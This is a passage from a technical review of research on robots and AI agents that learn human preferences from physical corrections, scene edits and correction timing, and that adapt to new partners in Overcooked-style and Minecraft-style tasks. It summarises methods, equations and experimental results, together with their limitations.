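Neither push traced the path the robot ended up taking. Because the robot learns weights instead of a route, it can apply a correction elsewhere in the task. In an example from Losey and colleagues, when someone moves the arm closer to one table, the robot also stays closer to the next table. They tested this in a simulation with a laptop, where the learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more.

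The rule is fast enough to run during the motion because it keeps only a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full probability distribution. In another simulation, with a point moving in a plane, its normalised regret was only slightly higher than that of a slower method that tracked the probability of each candidate preference (0.62 compared with 0.55). The simulated person behaved exactly as the noisily rational model predicts, which real people may not.

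### What happened when people pushed a real arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. In each of three tasks, a seven-joint robot arm carried a cup for 15 seconds, starting with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table, or pass over a laptop. Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled robot that never learned, and the order of the two robots varied between participants.

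People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than the robot that did not learn, and its path came closer to the desired one. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). On seven-point scales, participants rated the learning robot 5.10 on average for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.70 for the other robot. They also found it easier to work with and more collaborative, but no more predictable (4.70 compared with 4.90). One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do the job correctly.

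Unlike most of the evidence for zero-shot coordination, these results come from people and a physical robot. But the test was easy. The robot weighed only two features, and the researchers had told it which two. They also assigned the preferences, showing participants the desired path before each task, because they could not measure what each person privately wanted. The baseline could not learn at all, so the study shows that learning from pushes beats ignoring them, but not how it compares with a good policy trained in advance.

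### A push that changes too much

A person who pushes an arm with seven joints rarely changes only what they meant to change. Suppose the nudge away from the laptop, which raised clearance by 0.3, also tilts the cup and lowers its uprightness by 0.2. The update rule treats both changes as intended, so the robot gives the laptop more room but gives less weight to keeping the cup upright, and the person has to push again to correct this.

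Losey and colleagues address this by having the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In this example, it would learn about clearance and ignore the tilt. They first tried the rule on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one.

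Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both height and angle were wrong, the final weights were also clearly more accurate. When only the height was wrong, this rule disturbed the cup's angle less but learned the height less well. Neither rule saved people a significant amount of force or time on these short tasks.

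Choosing the largest change is also a guess about what the person meant. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) removes some of the guesswork by letting the person move the objects. Its method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person edits the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup beside it alone, the arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so the edit must be about the laptop. Scene edits can also express preferences that pushing the arm cannot, such as keeping a cup on the desk away from the laptop.

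FERRET learns from feature traces, short sequences that run from a situation where the problem is severe to one where it is absent. A neural network learns to give lower values along each trace. Ngui and colleagues tested several networks on a scene with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot should avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved the robot, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop, a network that represents each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper learned something close to the true preference. Networks that learn the relations between objects themselves avoided too wide an area. These networks did better on a different preference, to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, and correctly learned that the robot hardly needs to avoid the laptop when the cup is closed.

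Ngui and colleagues generated all of these traces themselves, and plan a user study to see how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. Replaying a motion while someone rearranges virtual objects also interrupts that person's work, so it may suit a teaching session better than a correction during the task, such as when the robot is carrying coffee over a keyboard.

### Preferences the robot has no feature for

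Both remedies so far assume that the robot can represent what the person cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for the angle of the cup. A person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright and accidentally changes the arm's height too. The ordinary update rule can only attribute the push to height, so the robot learns a preference the person does not have, and its path begins to oscillate as the person keeps correcting it. Tracking probabilities instead of a single estimate would not help, because a preference missing from the robot's list of possibilities has a prior of zero.

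Bobu and colleagues make β something for the robot to estimate. If some known preference explains the push well, the person looks reliable and β is high. If no known preference does, the person looks almost random, and the robot should suspect its own list. Estimating β and θ together is too slow during a motion, so the robot uses a shortcut. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

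β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of directions in which the person can apply force, and λ is the penalty on effort. With k = 2, λ = 1 and a push of strength 2, if the gentlest equivalent has strength 1.9, the person pushed almost straight towards the change the robot detected, and β̂ is about 2.6. If the gentlest equivalent has strength 0.5, most of the force went into something the robot does not represent, and β̂ falls to about 0.27.

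From recorded pushes with known purposes, Bobu and colleagues learned how β̂ relates to the chance that a known feature explains the push. The robot then scales its update by a probability p that depends on this estimate:

θ_new = θ_old + αp[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

When p is 1, this is the original rule. When p is 0, the robot keeps its old weights.

Another 12 participants corrected an arm that either had or lacked a feature for what they were correcting. When it lacked the feature, scaling the updates significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When it had the feature, scaled and unscaled updates performed about equally well. But participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or at completing the task the way they wanted. Lower confidence keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference, but it does not correct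 the angle of the cup.

The method can also be confident and wrong. In a related experiment, people guided the arm through a whole motion while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that none of its features explained their paths. From another, some of the paths happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that these people were protecting it. The robot can also fail to recognize a preference it does have a feature for. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula for that preference rewards lowering it immediately. A single natural motion therefore looked like noise, although the 12 people's motions together identified the right preference.

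The robot cannot tell from a low β̂ whether it is missing a feature or the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask when its confidence is low. Someone also has to supply the missing feature. The traces that FERRET builds on were originally a way to do this. The person moves the arm from where the problem is worst to where it disappears, and a network learns a new feature from that trace. This is more work than a push, but it can add a preference to the robot's list rather than only keep the robot from learning a false one.

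### When people push, and in what order

After several corrections, the update rule amounts to

θ = θ₀ + α × (the sum of all the feature differences),

where θ₀ is the robot's initial estimate. A sum doesn't depend on order, so the same feature differences in reverse order give the same weights. The time of each push appears nowhere in the formula, and nor do the moments when the person watched the robot and left it alone, because without a push the two paths are identical and the difference is zero.

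In an intricate task, people often need several pushes to correct one robot motion. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that these pushes are connected, so a robot that treats them as independent misses crucial information. For example, a small second push in the opposite direction might mean that the first went slightly too far, not that the person has two conflicting wishes.

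The moment when a person first touches the robot also helps reveal their goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a network to predict when someone will intervene, given the robot's motion and a possible goal. Its seven inputs include how far the arm has strayed from a natural path, how steadily it moves, and how easily an observer could tell where it is heading. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing of the intervention. If all goals are equally likely at first, the probability of a goal is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would have intervened at that moment. For example, if the person grabs the arm just after it turns away from the left-hand shelf, that shelf becomes a more likely goal.

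The robot's early guess at the goal improved when it combined this timing with where the person gripped the arm and the direction in which they started to move it. That could let the robot help finish a correction instead of waiting for the person to complete it. Timing added little once the person had let go, when the robot was trying to learn exactly which final positions were acceptable. By then, it could presumably get most of the information it needed from the release point.

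*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) draws comparisons from what happens before and after a person intervenes. The corrected path ranks above the path that the robot had planned. Ranking the steps before the intervention requires an assumption about how the person loses patience. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour looks worse at every step until the person steps in. Another assumes that it looks better at first, peaks and then declines, and estimates the position of the peak from the data. A network then learns a value for each situation so that the values agree with as many of these comparisons as possible. Unlike the original update, this method does not require an estimate of the exact path that the person had in mind, and the correction only has to be better than the path it replaced.

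Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparisons from after the intervention were especially useful for inferring the goal, and comparisons from before it were useful for predicting when someone would intervene. Using both gave strong results on both tasks, including for people whose data was not used to train the network. These tests on recorded corrections show that simple updates miss useful information, but tests on a live robot are still needed to find out whether using it leads to fewer pushes.

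### A competent robot gets different corrections

All of these methods treat a push as evidence of what the person wants, but the person's opinion of the robot also affects when they push. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, where legibility means how easily people can read the robot's goal from its motion. People tended to intervene earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily.

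If a person corrects a path that was already fine, the update rule still treats the corrected path as better and shifts the robot's weights away from good values. These unnecessary corrections may become more common as the robot learns, because it will look more competent. An early push would also mean different things for a robot that usually succeeds and one that usually fails, so a timing model fitted to one could be wrong for the other.

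The natural reply is to include the robot's behaviour in the model of the person. The 2026 timing network partly does this, since its inputs include legibility and progress towards the goal, but all its inputs describe only the motion in progress. Someone who has watched the same arm succeed fifty times may judge that motion differently from someone who has just seen it drop a cup, yet the network receives the same inputs in both cases.

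### The person pays for the lessons

A robot that starts with little knowledge needs more correction from the person. The rule that updates one feature at a time needs at least one update for every wrong weight, so twenty wrong weights require at least twenty updates, each while someone has a hand on the arm. Corrections also tend to come late. For example, a person may grab the arm only after coffee has started to spill.

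The Berkeley experiments put little burden on participants. The robot had only one or two wrong weights, the features were easy to understand, and the participants had come to the laboratory to correct a robot. People at home would probably have less patience and more features to fix. In the update rule, any prior knowledge the robot has about people has to be in θ₀, and the researchers deliberately set θ₀ wrong so that participants would have something to correct. If θ₀ had been closer to what participants wanted, they would have had to push the robot less under the same rule.

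## The case for training a prior and then updating it

Suppose a person hands a robot twenty dishes, each of a different kind, and the size rule and the colour rule disagree about every one. As before, 80% of people sort by size and 20% by colour. The table compares the mistakes that three robots would make.

| Robot | Mistakes with a size sorter | Mistakes with a colour sorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
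| Always sorts by size | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Has no prior and learns a shelf for each kind of dish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Knows both rules and how common they are, and updates after each correction | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The second robot has to guess where every dish goes, because learning where the bowl goes gives it no information about the mug. The third robot's prior gives it a good first guess and also links the dishes, so moving one bowl settles where the other nineteen dishes go. A good prior therefore makes each correction more useful, and corrections help people when the first guess doesn't suit them.

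This is the main argument for hybrid methods, though the example favors them because everyone in it follows one of two known rules. There is also a computational argument. Newman and colleagues update a small linear model after each correction. That model is fast, but it can't learn as much from a big dataset as a large network can, so their method, BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human Agent Collaboration), uses a large network to choose the small model's starting weights.

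### A large network that sets up a small one

The small model is a table of weights with a row for each object and a column for each location. The robot puts each object in the location with the highest weight in its row. The large network is a transformer that takes a history of placements and corrections and outputs the whole table. In training, Newman and colleagues compare the placement the table produces with the one the simulated person wanted, and adjust the transformer to reduce the error.

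During the task, each correction changes the table directly:

θ_new = θ_old + α[E(o, l_person) − E(o, l_robot)]

θ is the table, o is the object, and l_robot and l_person are the locations that the robot and the person chose. E(o, l) is a table with a 1 in the cell for object o and location l and 0 everywhere else. The rule has the same form as the update from pushes in the previous section. If the robot and the person chose the same location, the two terms cancel and θ doesn't change.

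Suppose the robot puts a blue bowl on the top shelf, the person moves it to the bottom, and α is 1.

| Object | Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bowl, before the correction | 2.0 | 1.5 | Top |
| Blue bowl, after the correction | 1.0 | 2.5 | Bottom |
| Blue mug, before and after | 1.8 | 1.2 | Top |

The robot will put the next blue bowl on the bottom shelf, but it will still put the blue mug on top because the table has no entry for colour. The fast update mostly memorises objects one at a time. The transformer can generalise from one blue object to another because it has trained on many people and its input includes earlier corrections.

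Newman and colleagues used a learning rate of 10, the highest they tried. At that rate, one correction shifts the difference in preference between two locations by 20, which would reverse any starting preference smaller than that. The prior then matters mainly for the first placement of each object. Such a high rate suits their simulated people, who correct every mistake and never make accidental corrections.

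The researchers generated 1,000 training preferences, grouped around four types, and tested on 100 others. The table gives the percentage of correct placements before any online updates.

| Objects and locations | Transformer that outputs a table of weights | Transformer that outputs a placement directly | Small linear network that outputs a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 67.3 | 60.3 | 51.8 |
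| 25 | 41.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |

With 25 objects, making the transformer output a table raised its accuracy from 16.0% to 41.2%. Even the small network beat the unrestricted transformer on that task, so the form of the prior mattered as much as the network's capacity.

The networks' input includes earlier steps with the same simulated person, so these "zero-shot" scores include placements made both with and without evidence of that person's preference. Accuracy on the first dish could be lower.

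Over 20 episodes with a fixed preference, BLR-HAC performed about as well as a transformer retrained between episodes. Both started well ahead of a linear model with no prior, which never caught up in the largest task. A BLR-HAC update takes 2 × objects × locations operations, or 1,250 with 25 objects and 25 locations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer. But an ordinary laptop can do 400 million operations in well under a second, so the saving would matter more with a larger network or a weaker computer.

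In another test, the person's preference was replaced with a different random one after episode 10. Every method's accuracy fell. BLR-HAC's fell least, but in the largest task it then recovered more slowly than the transformer. Newman and colleagues suggest that the transformer made better use of the accumulated data. The table's structure may also explain part of the gap, since someone whose preferences have changed has to correct BLR-HAC separately for each object.

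All of this evidence comes from simulation, and the simulated people suit the method unusually well because they choose locations using the same kind of weight table that BLR-HAC learns. Real people may decide where a dish goes by looking at what is already in the dishwasher, which such a table can't represent.

### Recognising a partner's strategy

BLR-HAC learns what a person wants, whereas TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, learns how a partner acts when both share a goal. During play, TALENTS chooses among responses it learned before the game, and its network weights stay fixed.

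Training begins with 500 to 700 recorded games between simulated cooks. As in GAMMA, one network summarises a cook's play, in this case over 50 steps, and a second uses the summary to predict the cook's next 50 actions. An algorithm then clusters similar strategies, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best, which was 11 in one kitchen.

The agent next practises with partners generated from the clusters. In each game it knows its partner's cluster, and it learns adjustments for that cluster that make some actions more likely and others less likely. This gives it one policy with 11 variations. With a stranger, it has to work out which variation to use.

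At every step, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. Let p_c be the probability that cluster c gave to the action the partner actually took, and w_c the cluster's current weight. The agent first rewards good predictions:

w̃_c = w_c · p_c^η / Σ_k w_k · p_k^η

The sum runs over all K clusters. If η were 1, this would be Bayes' rule. TALENTS uses 0.2, so five observations count as much as one would under Bayes' rule. It then moves a fraction s of the total weight into a common pool and divides it equally among the clusters:

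w_c,new = (1 − s) · w̃_c + s/K

This second step gives the fixed-share algorithm its name. With s = 0.4 and 11 clusters, every cluster keeps at least 3.6% of the weight, however badly it has predicted the partner. The agent then uses the response for the cluster with the most weight.

Suppose there are only two clusters, and the partner follows the first. The first cluster gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.6, and the second gives each a probability of 0.3. Without sharing, the ratio between the clusters' weights reaches about a million to one after 100 actions. If a new partner who follows the second cluster then takes over, the agent needs another 100 actions to bring the weights level. With sharing, the first cluster's weight never rises above about 0.55, and two actions by the new partner bring it below half.

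The same short memory makes the agent easier to mislead. In this example, two uncharacteristic actions by the original partner would also change its response. A smaller s would make the agent steadier but slower to detect a real change.

The researchers tested the sharing mechanism by replacing a simulated partner at step 1,200 of a 2,400-step game. A version of TALENTS without sharing failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half. This is good evidence that sharing helps with abrupt changes, though a person is more likely to change gradually or mix two strategies.

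Fixed-share also comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a sequence of T steps that divides into m periods, each with its own best cluster, tracking regret grows no faster than

√( T · (m ln K + m ln(T/m)) ).

The average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero if the number of periods stays small compared with T. The paper concludes that with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the response to the most similar known strategy. But the losses in the algorithm measure errors in predicting the partner's actions, so the bound doesn't directly apply to the team's score. The bound also assumes the best sharing rate for the number of changes. For one change in 2,400 steps, that rate would be roughly 0.0004, about a thousandth of the rate TALENTS uses.

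In simulation, the researchers compared TALENTS with GAMMA and a plain best response. They trained all three methods on each of three partner populations and tested them with 12 new partners. The test partners had learned habits, such as chopping ingredients or avoiding the washing-up, because their training rewarded or penalised these actions. One of the training populations was trained in the same way. The table gives average scores for TALENTS and the plain best response.

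| Training population | Method | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| Maximum entropy | TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| Maximum entropy | Best response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Rewarded habits | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| Rewarded habits | Best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

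TALENTS scored higher in three of the kitchens, although the difference in the Ring kitchen almost disappeared when both methods trained with partners like those in the test. In Forced Coordination, the best response scored higher with all three populations. Each cook there has a clearly separate job, so recognising a strategy helps less. The researchers also suggest that TALENTS practised with too many incompetent partners. When a partner doesn't do their job, the team delivers nothing and the agent learns little. The training procedure made this worse by selecting partners more often when the agent scored badly with them.

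They then recruited 119 people online, each of whom played three four-minute games, one with each method. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. Players also rated it higher than the plain best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed, so faster movement doesn't explain the result. The games included Forced Coordination, but the reported advantage is an average over three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether TALENTS is still weak in that kitchen when it plays with people.

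### Acting to find out

TALENTS always uses the response for the leading cluster, which can be a mistake when the lead is small. Suppose one response earns 10 points with the first type of partner and nothing with the second, another does the reverse, and a cautious response earns 7 with either. If the agent is 55% sure that it has the first type, the matching response earns 5.5 points on average, so the cautious one is better. At 80%, the matching response earns 8 on average and is better.

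During an episode, MeLIBA (Zintgraf et al., 2021) updates an estimate of the partner's type and a measure of confidence in that estimate, and the agent responds to both. The network has to learn during training how to update this belief, because MeLIBA, unlike TALENTS, has no explicit list of types and weights.

An agent can only improve its belief about a partner if it sees the partner do something informative. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, study a version of Overcooked in which this often doesn't happen. The agent prepares dishes in one room and passes them over a counter to a partner in another. The game has six ingredients and nine recipes, and the partner handles only the ones they like. A wall hides half of the kitchen, so the agent may have to walk around it to see what the partner is doing. Because the walk earns no points,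 an agent trained in the ordinary way quickly learns not to take it.

Their method, PACE, pays the agent for finding out. During training, a network looks at the history with the current partner and guesses which member of the training population it is. The agent's reward is

r = r_task + c · P(correct partner | history),

where r_task is the game's reward and c sets the value of identification. The agent therefore earns more when its actions produce evidence that gives the partner away. The researchers gradually reduce c to zero, so that by the end of training the agent explores only if the information helps it serve more food. With a new partner there is no identification bonus, and the agent relies on the habits of exploration it has learned.

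PACE trained with 18 partners and then played five episodes with each of nine others. It succeeded 55.3% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for the alternatives. Without the reward for identifying partners, its success rate fell to 17.3%. The network was still learning to identify partners from the evidence, but the agent had no incentive to collect that evidence.

One of the alternatives, GSCU, falls back on a generally safe policy when its estimate of its partner is uncertain. This failed because the safe policy rarely made a dish that the partner wanted. The partner mostly stood still, so GSCU had nothing to learn from and its estimate stayed uncertain. Such caution may be sensible when there is a physical danger, but it can also prevent a robot from ever learning what someone wants.

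Ma and colleagues also changed the partner after five of ten episodes. PACE's success rate was 43.5%, down from 55.3% with a constant partner. It detected the change from the rewards it received, then erased its history and started exploring again. This would be harder at home, where the robot may have no score to use for detecting a change.

PACE learns to maximise the total reward over several episodes, so a slow start can lead to higher reward later, but the method may not suit a single encounter. In preliminary tests, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports an average score of 313 for PACE, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 344 for a plain best response. The paper explains that PACE adapts between episodes and couldn't form a belief quickly enough within one. These tests used the TALENTS researchers' version of the game, and neither they nor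 Ma and colleagues tested PACE with people.

### Inferring a building from a few blocks

A list of nine recipes is short enough to explore, but *AssistanceZero* handles a much larger range of goals. Its assistant helps a player build a house in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. The player and assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

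The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to its rewards. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so PPO soon learned to build almost nothing. Even after several improvements, it contributed only about 7% of the structure. The researchers think it failed because it had to learn both what the player wanted and how to help from a very noisy reward, at the same time.

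AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each of the assistant's possible actions
- an estimate of the future reward
- a probability for each block type in every cell of the finished building
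- a prediction of the player's next action.

The assistant can't see the goal and doesn't control the player, so the search needs predictions of both. To evaluate a possible action, the assistant predicts how the player would respond and averages the reward over the buildings the player might want. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that a cell should contain brick, placing a brick there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting for more evidence may be better.

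Training also requires a simulated player. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator predicted individual actions well but worked too slowly. After ten minutes it had finished 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. Adding a search for rewarding actions raised this to 75%, and the behaviour stayed fairly human. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward were too fast and predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them were the worst.

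With the improved simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3% and hardly reduced the player's work.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small. The researchers also assigned each person a house and displayed its plan, so the study measures how well the assistant infers an assigned goal. People who are still deciding what they want might give less consistent evidence.

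Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant used corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and it removed the others at that height. Unlike BLR-HAC's table update, AssistanceZero can generalise from one correction in this way because its network has learned from many houses that the top of a wall is usually level.

The network's weights don't change during the game, and in simulation the assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training. It can therefore adapt using only a fixed network that takes the growing history as input, and engineers can test it before release like any other frozen policy. But the test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would respond to someone building a bridge or a deliberately crooked wall.

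### Choosing among learned skills

Two papers from May 2026 divide the agent's policy into levels. In both, a manager network selects a skill based on the state of the game, and a controller network carries it out over several steps. A separate output determines when to stop and select again. The agent has six skills, or five in the Forced Coordination layout. One skill might be moving clockwise around the kitchen, which the manager selects when the partner is doing the same.

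If such an agent learns only from the reward for soup, its skills tend to become identical. Each one drifts towards whatever works best on average, and the manager has no real choice left. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, prevent this by giving the controller an extra reward when its actions under the current skill differ from its average actions across all skills:

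r_extra = KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )

Here z is the skill, s is the state of the game, and KL measures how different two probability distributions are. The reward is zero if every skill leads to the same behaviour. Different behaviour isn't necessarily useful, so the researchers reduce the weight of this reward during training, which makes the reward for soup more important.

The second method, PASD, sets a stricter standard for each skill. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) compares situations that arise when the agent uses a skill with several partners. The agent earns extra reward when situations from the same skill resemble one another and differ from those from other skills. This discourages it from treating a small, irrelevant change in its own movements as a new skill.

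Both methods outscored Fictitious Co-Play and HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method, in five kitchens, first with new simulated partners and then with a human proxy. In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, the two new methods scored 149 and 150 with the proxy, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 119 and HiPT scored 93. The simulated results give no clear reason to prefer one of the new methods over the other.

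The human studies are harder to interpret. Each compared a new method only with HiPT and found that the new method scored higher in all five kitchens. But the two papers report the same ten averages after rounding, even though one analysed 24 participants and the other 19. Both describe the improvement as 22% to 47%, while their tables imply about 30% to 75%. Until the researchers explain these figures, the studies shouldn't count as two independent confirmations that the approach works with people.

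### What the prior cannot express

These methods adapt quickly because they have already narrowed down what a partner might do or want. TALENTS matches a partner to one of a few clusters, the hierarchical agents choose among five or six skills, and AssistanceZero predicts something like the houses in its dataset. None of them creates a new cluster or skill for someone who doesn't fit. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that TALENTS can truly generalise only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data. Ma and colleagues likewise say that PACE needs a diverse training population.

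In the TALENTS results, the same adaptation rule generally worked better when the prior matched the partner. When the training partners came from the same procedure as the test partners, the average score in the Open kitchen was 842, compared with 710 and 721 for the other two populations. The average also rose in Forced Coordination and Ring, but hardly at all in Hallway. The margins of error are wide and all the partners were simulated, so these results give a rough measure of the effect.

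A larger library doesn't always help. In a separate test, TALENTS scored 866 with 11 clusters but only 649 with 16, about the same as with one. Dividing similar behaviour more finely may give the agent less practice with each response and more chances to choose the wrong one. It also doesn't add behaviour missing from the original games.

The weights may not show that every cluster is a poor match for the partner. Suppose that two clusters assign probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 to a partner's action. The first cluster's weight rises by as much as if the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.3, because the ratio is the same. The update compares the clusters only with each other, so one can gain the highest weight even when neither resembles the partner. A robot could detect this by also tracking how well its best cluster predicts in absolute terms, much as Bobu and colleagues' method looks for pushes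 that no known preference explains. The robot would then need a way to respond when even its best cluster predicts poorly.

One option is to reserve part of the prior for people who follow no known rule. Suppose a dishwasher robot gives 95% of its prior to the size and colour rules and 5% to the possibility that each kind of dish has its own shelf. Under both rules, the next two dishes belong on the top shelf, but the person moves them to the bottom. If such a move has a probability of 0.1 under each rule and 0.5 under the individual-shelf hypothesis, the odds in favour of individual shelves rise from 1:19 to 25:19 after the second correction. The robot can then start learning slowly, one dish at a time. Reserving the 5% has little effect with people who follow one of the rules.

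Even this reserve covers only preferences that assign each dish to one shelf. Suppose someone wants the blue bowl on the bottom shelf when the pans are clean and on the top shelf when the pans need the space, and these situations alternate. Under BLR-HAC's update, the first correction raises the bowl's weight for the bottom shelf. The next time, the robot puts the bowl there, the person moves it to the top, and the second correction cancels the first. As long as the situations keep alternating, the robot will put the bowl on the wrong shelf every time, because each correction favors the shelf that will be wrong next.

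## Do training and test partners resemble real people?

A robot that relies on its prior works well only with people the prior covers, and engineers usually test it on more simulated people. Suppose they train the dishwasher robot on simulated people who sort dishes by size or colour, then test it on new ones from the same program. It averages 0.2 mistakes per person over twenty dishes. Now suppose that 30% of real people follow neither rule and instead have a separate shelf in mind for each kind of dish. The robot's rules are right about half the time for these people, so it makes about ten mistakes per person. The true average is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.14 mistakes, nearly sixteen times the test result. The test can't reveal this gap because the same program generated both the training and test partners.

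### Unfamiliar situations in the original Overcooked

Much of the evidence for zero-shot coordination comes from cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs. When two such agents score far less together than each does with its own copy, researchers usually blame clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation for most of the loss in Overcooked. They argue that an unfamiliar partner's habits lead the agent into situations it never met in training, where it plays badly.

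They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, an odd number means one animal and an even number means the other, so Bob can always work out the answer without any agreement. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice tended to press. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

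To find out how much of this happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play, then ten more in self-play that started from a wider range of game states. They collected these starting states by repeatedly letting the agents play one another and saving every tenth state. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The table gives average scores.

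| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with its copy | Ordinary self-play: with a stranger | Varied starts: with its copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

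In two kitchens, agents that had not trained together already played almost perfectly. In Forced Coordination, varied starting points closed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The other two kitchens support this less strongly, since the gap fell only from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. The saved states used as starting points also came from games among the same agents that later met in the test, so the experiment is useful for diagnosing why agents fail but not for preparing them for partners nobody has met.

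The finding changes how to read many of the Overcooked results in earlier sections. State blocking and cross-environment training both put agents into unusual situations, so some of their advantage may come from making agents harder to confuse rather than better at understanding what a partner is doing. Being harder to confuse is still useful. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. But people also differ in their conventions, as the study of CoMeDi found, and ten agents trained with the same procedure may have fewer mismatched conventions with one another than with a person.

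### Kitchens where the partners must work out a signal

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game. Each cook can see only the nearby part of the kitchen, the recipe varies, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. This resembles an assistance game, because one player knows what is wanted and the other has to find out. But learning the recipe is easier than learning a stranger's preference, since the recipe comes from a known list and both players get the same reward for cooking it.

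The new layouts differ in how the second cook can learn the recipe:

- In the grounded coordination layouts, the cook who sees the recipe can pay a small cost to press a button that displays it.
- In the test-time protocol layouts there is no button, but the game confirms each correct delivery, so two strangers can work out the meaning of a signal by trial and error.
- In the demo cook layouts, the second cook has to watch which ingredients the first one puts in the pot.

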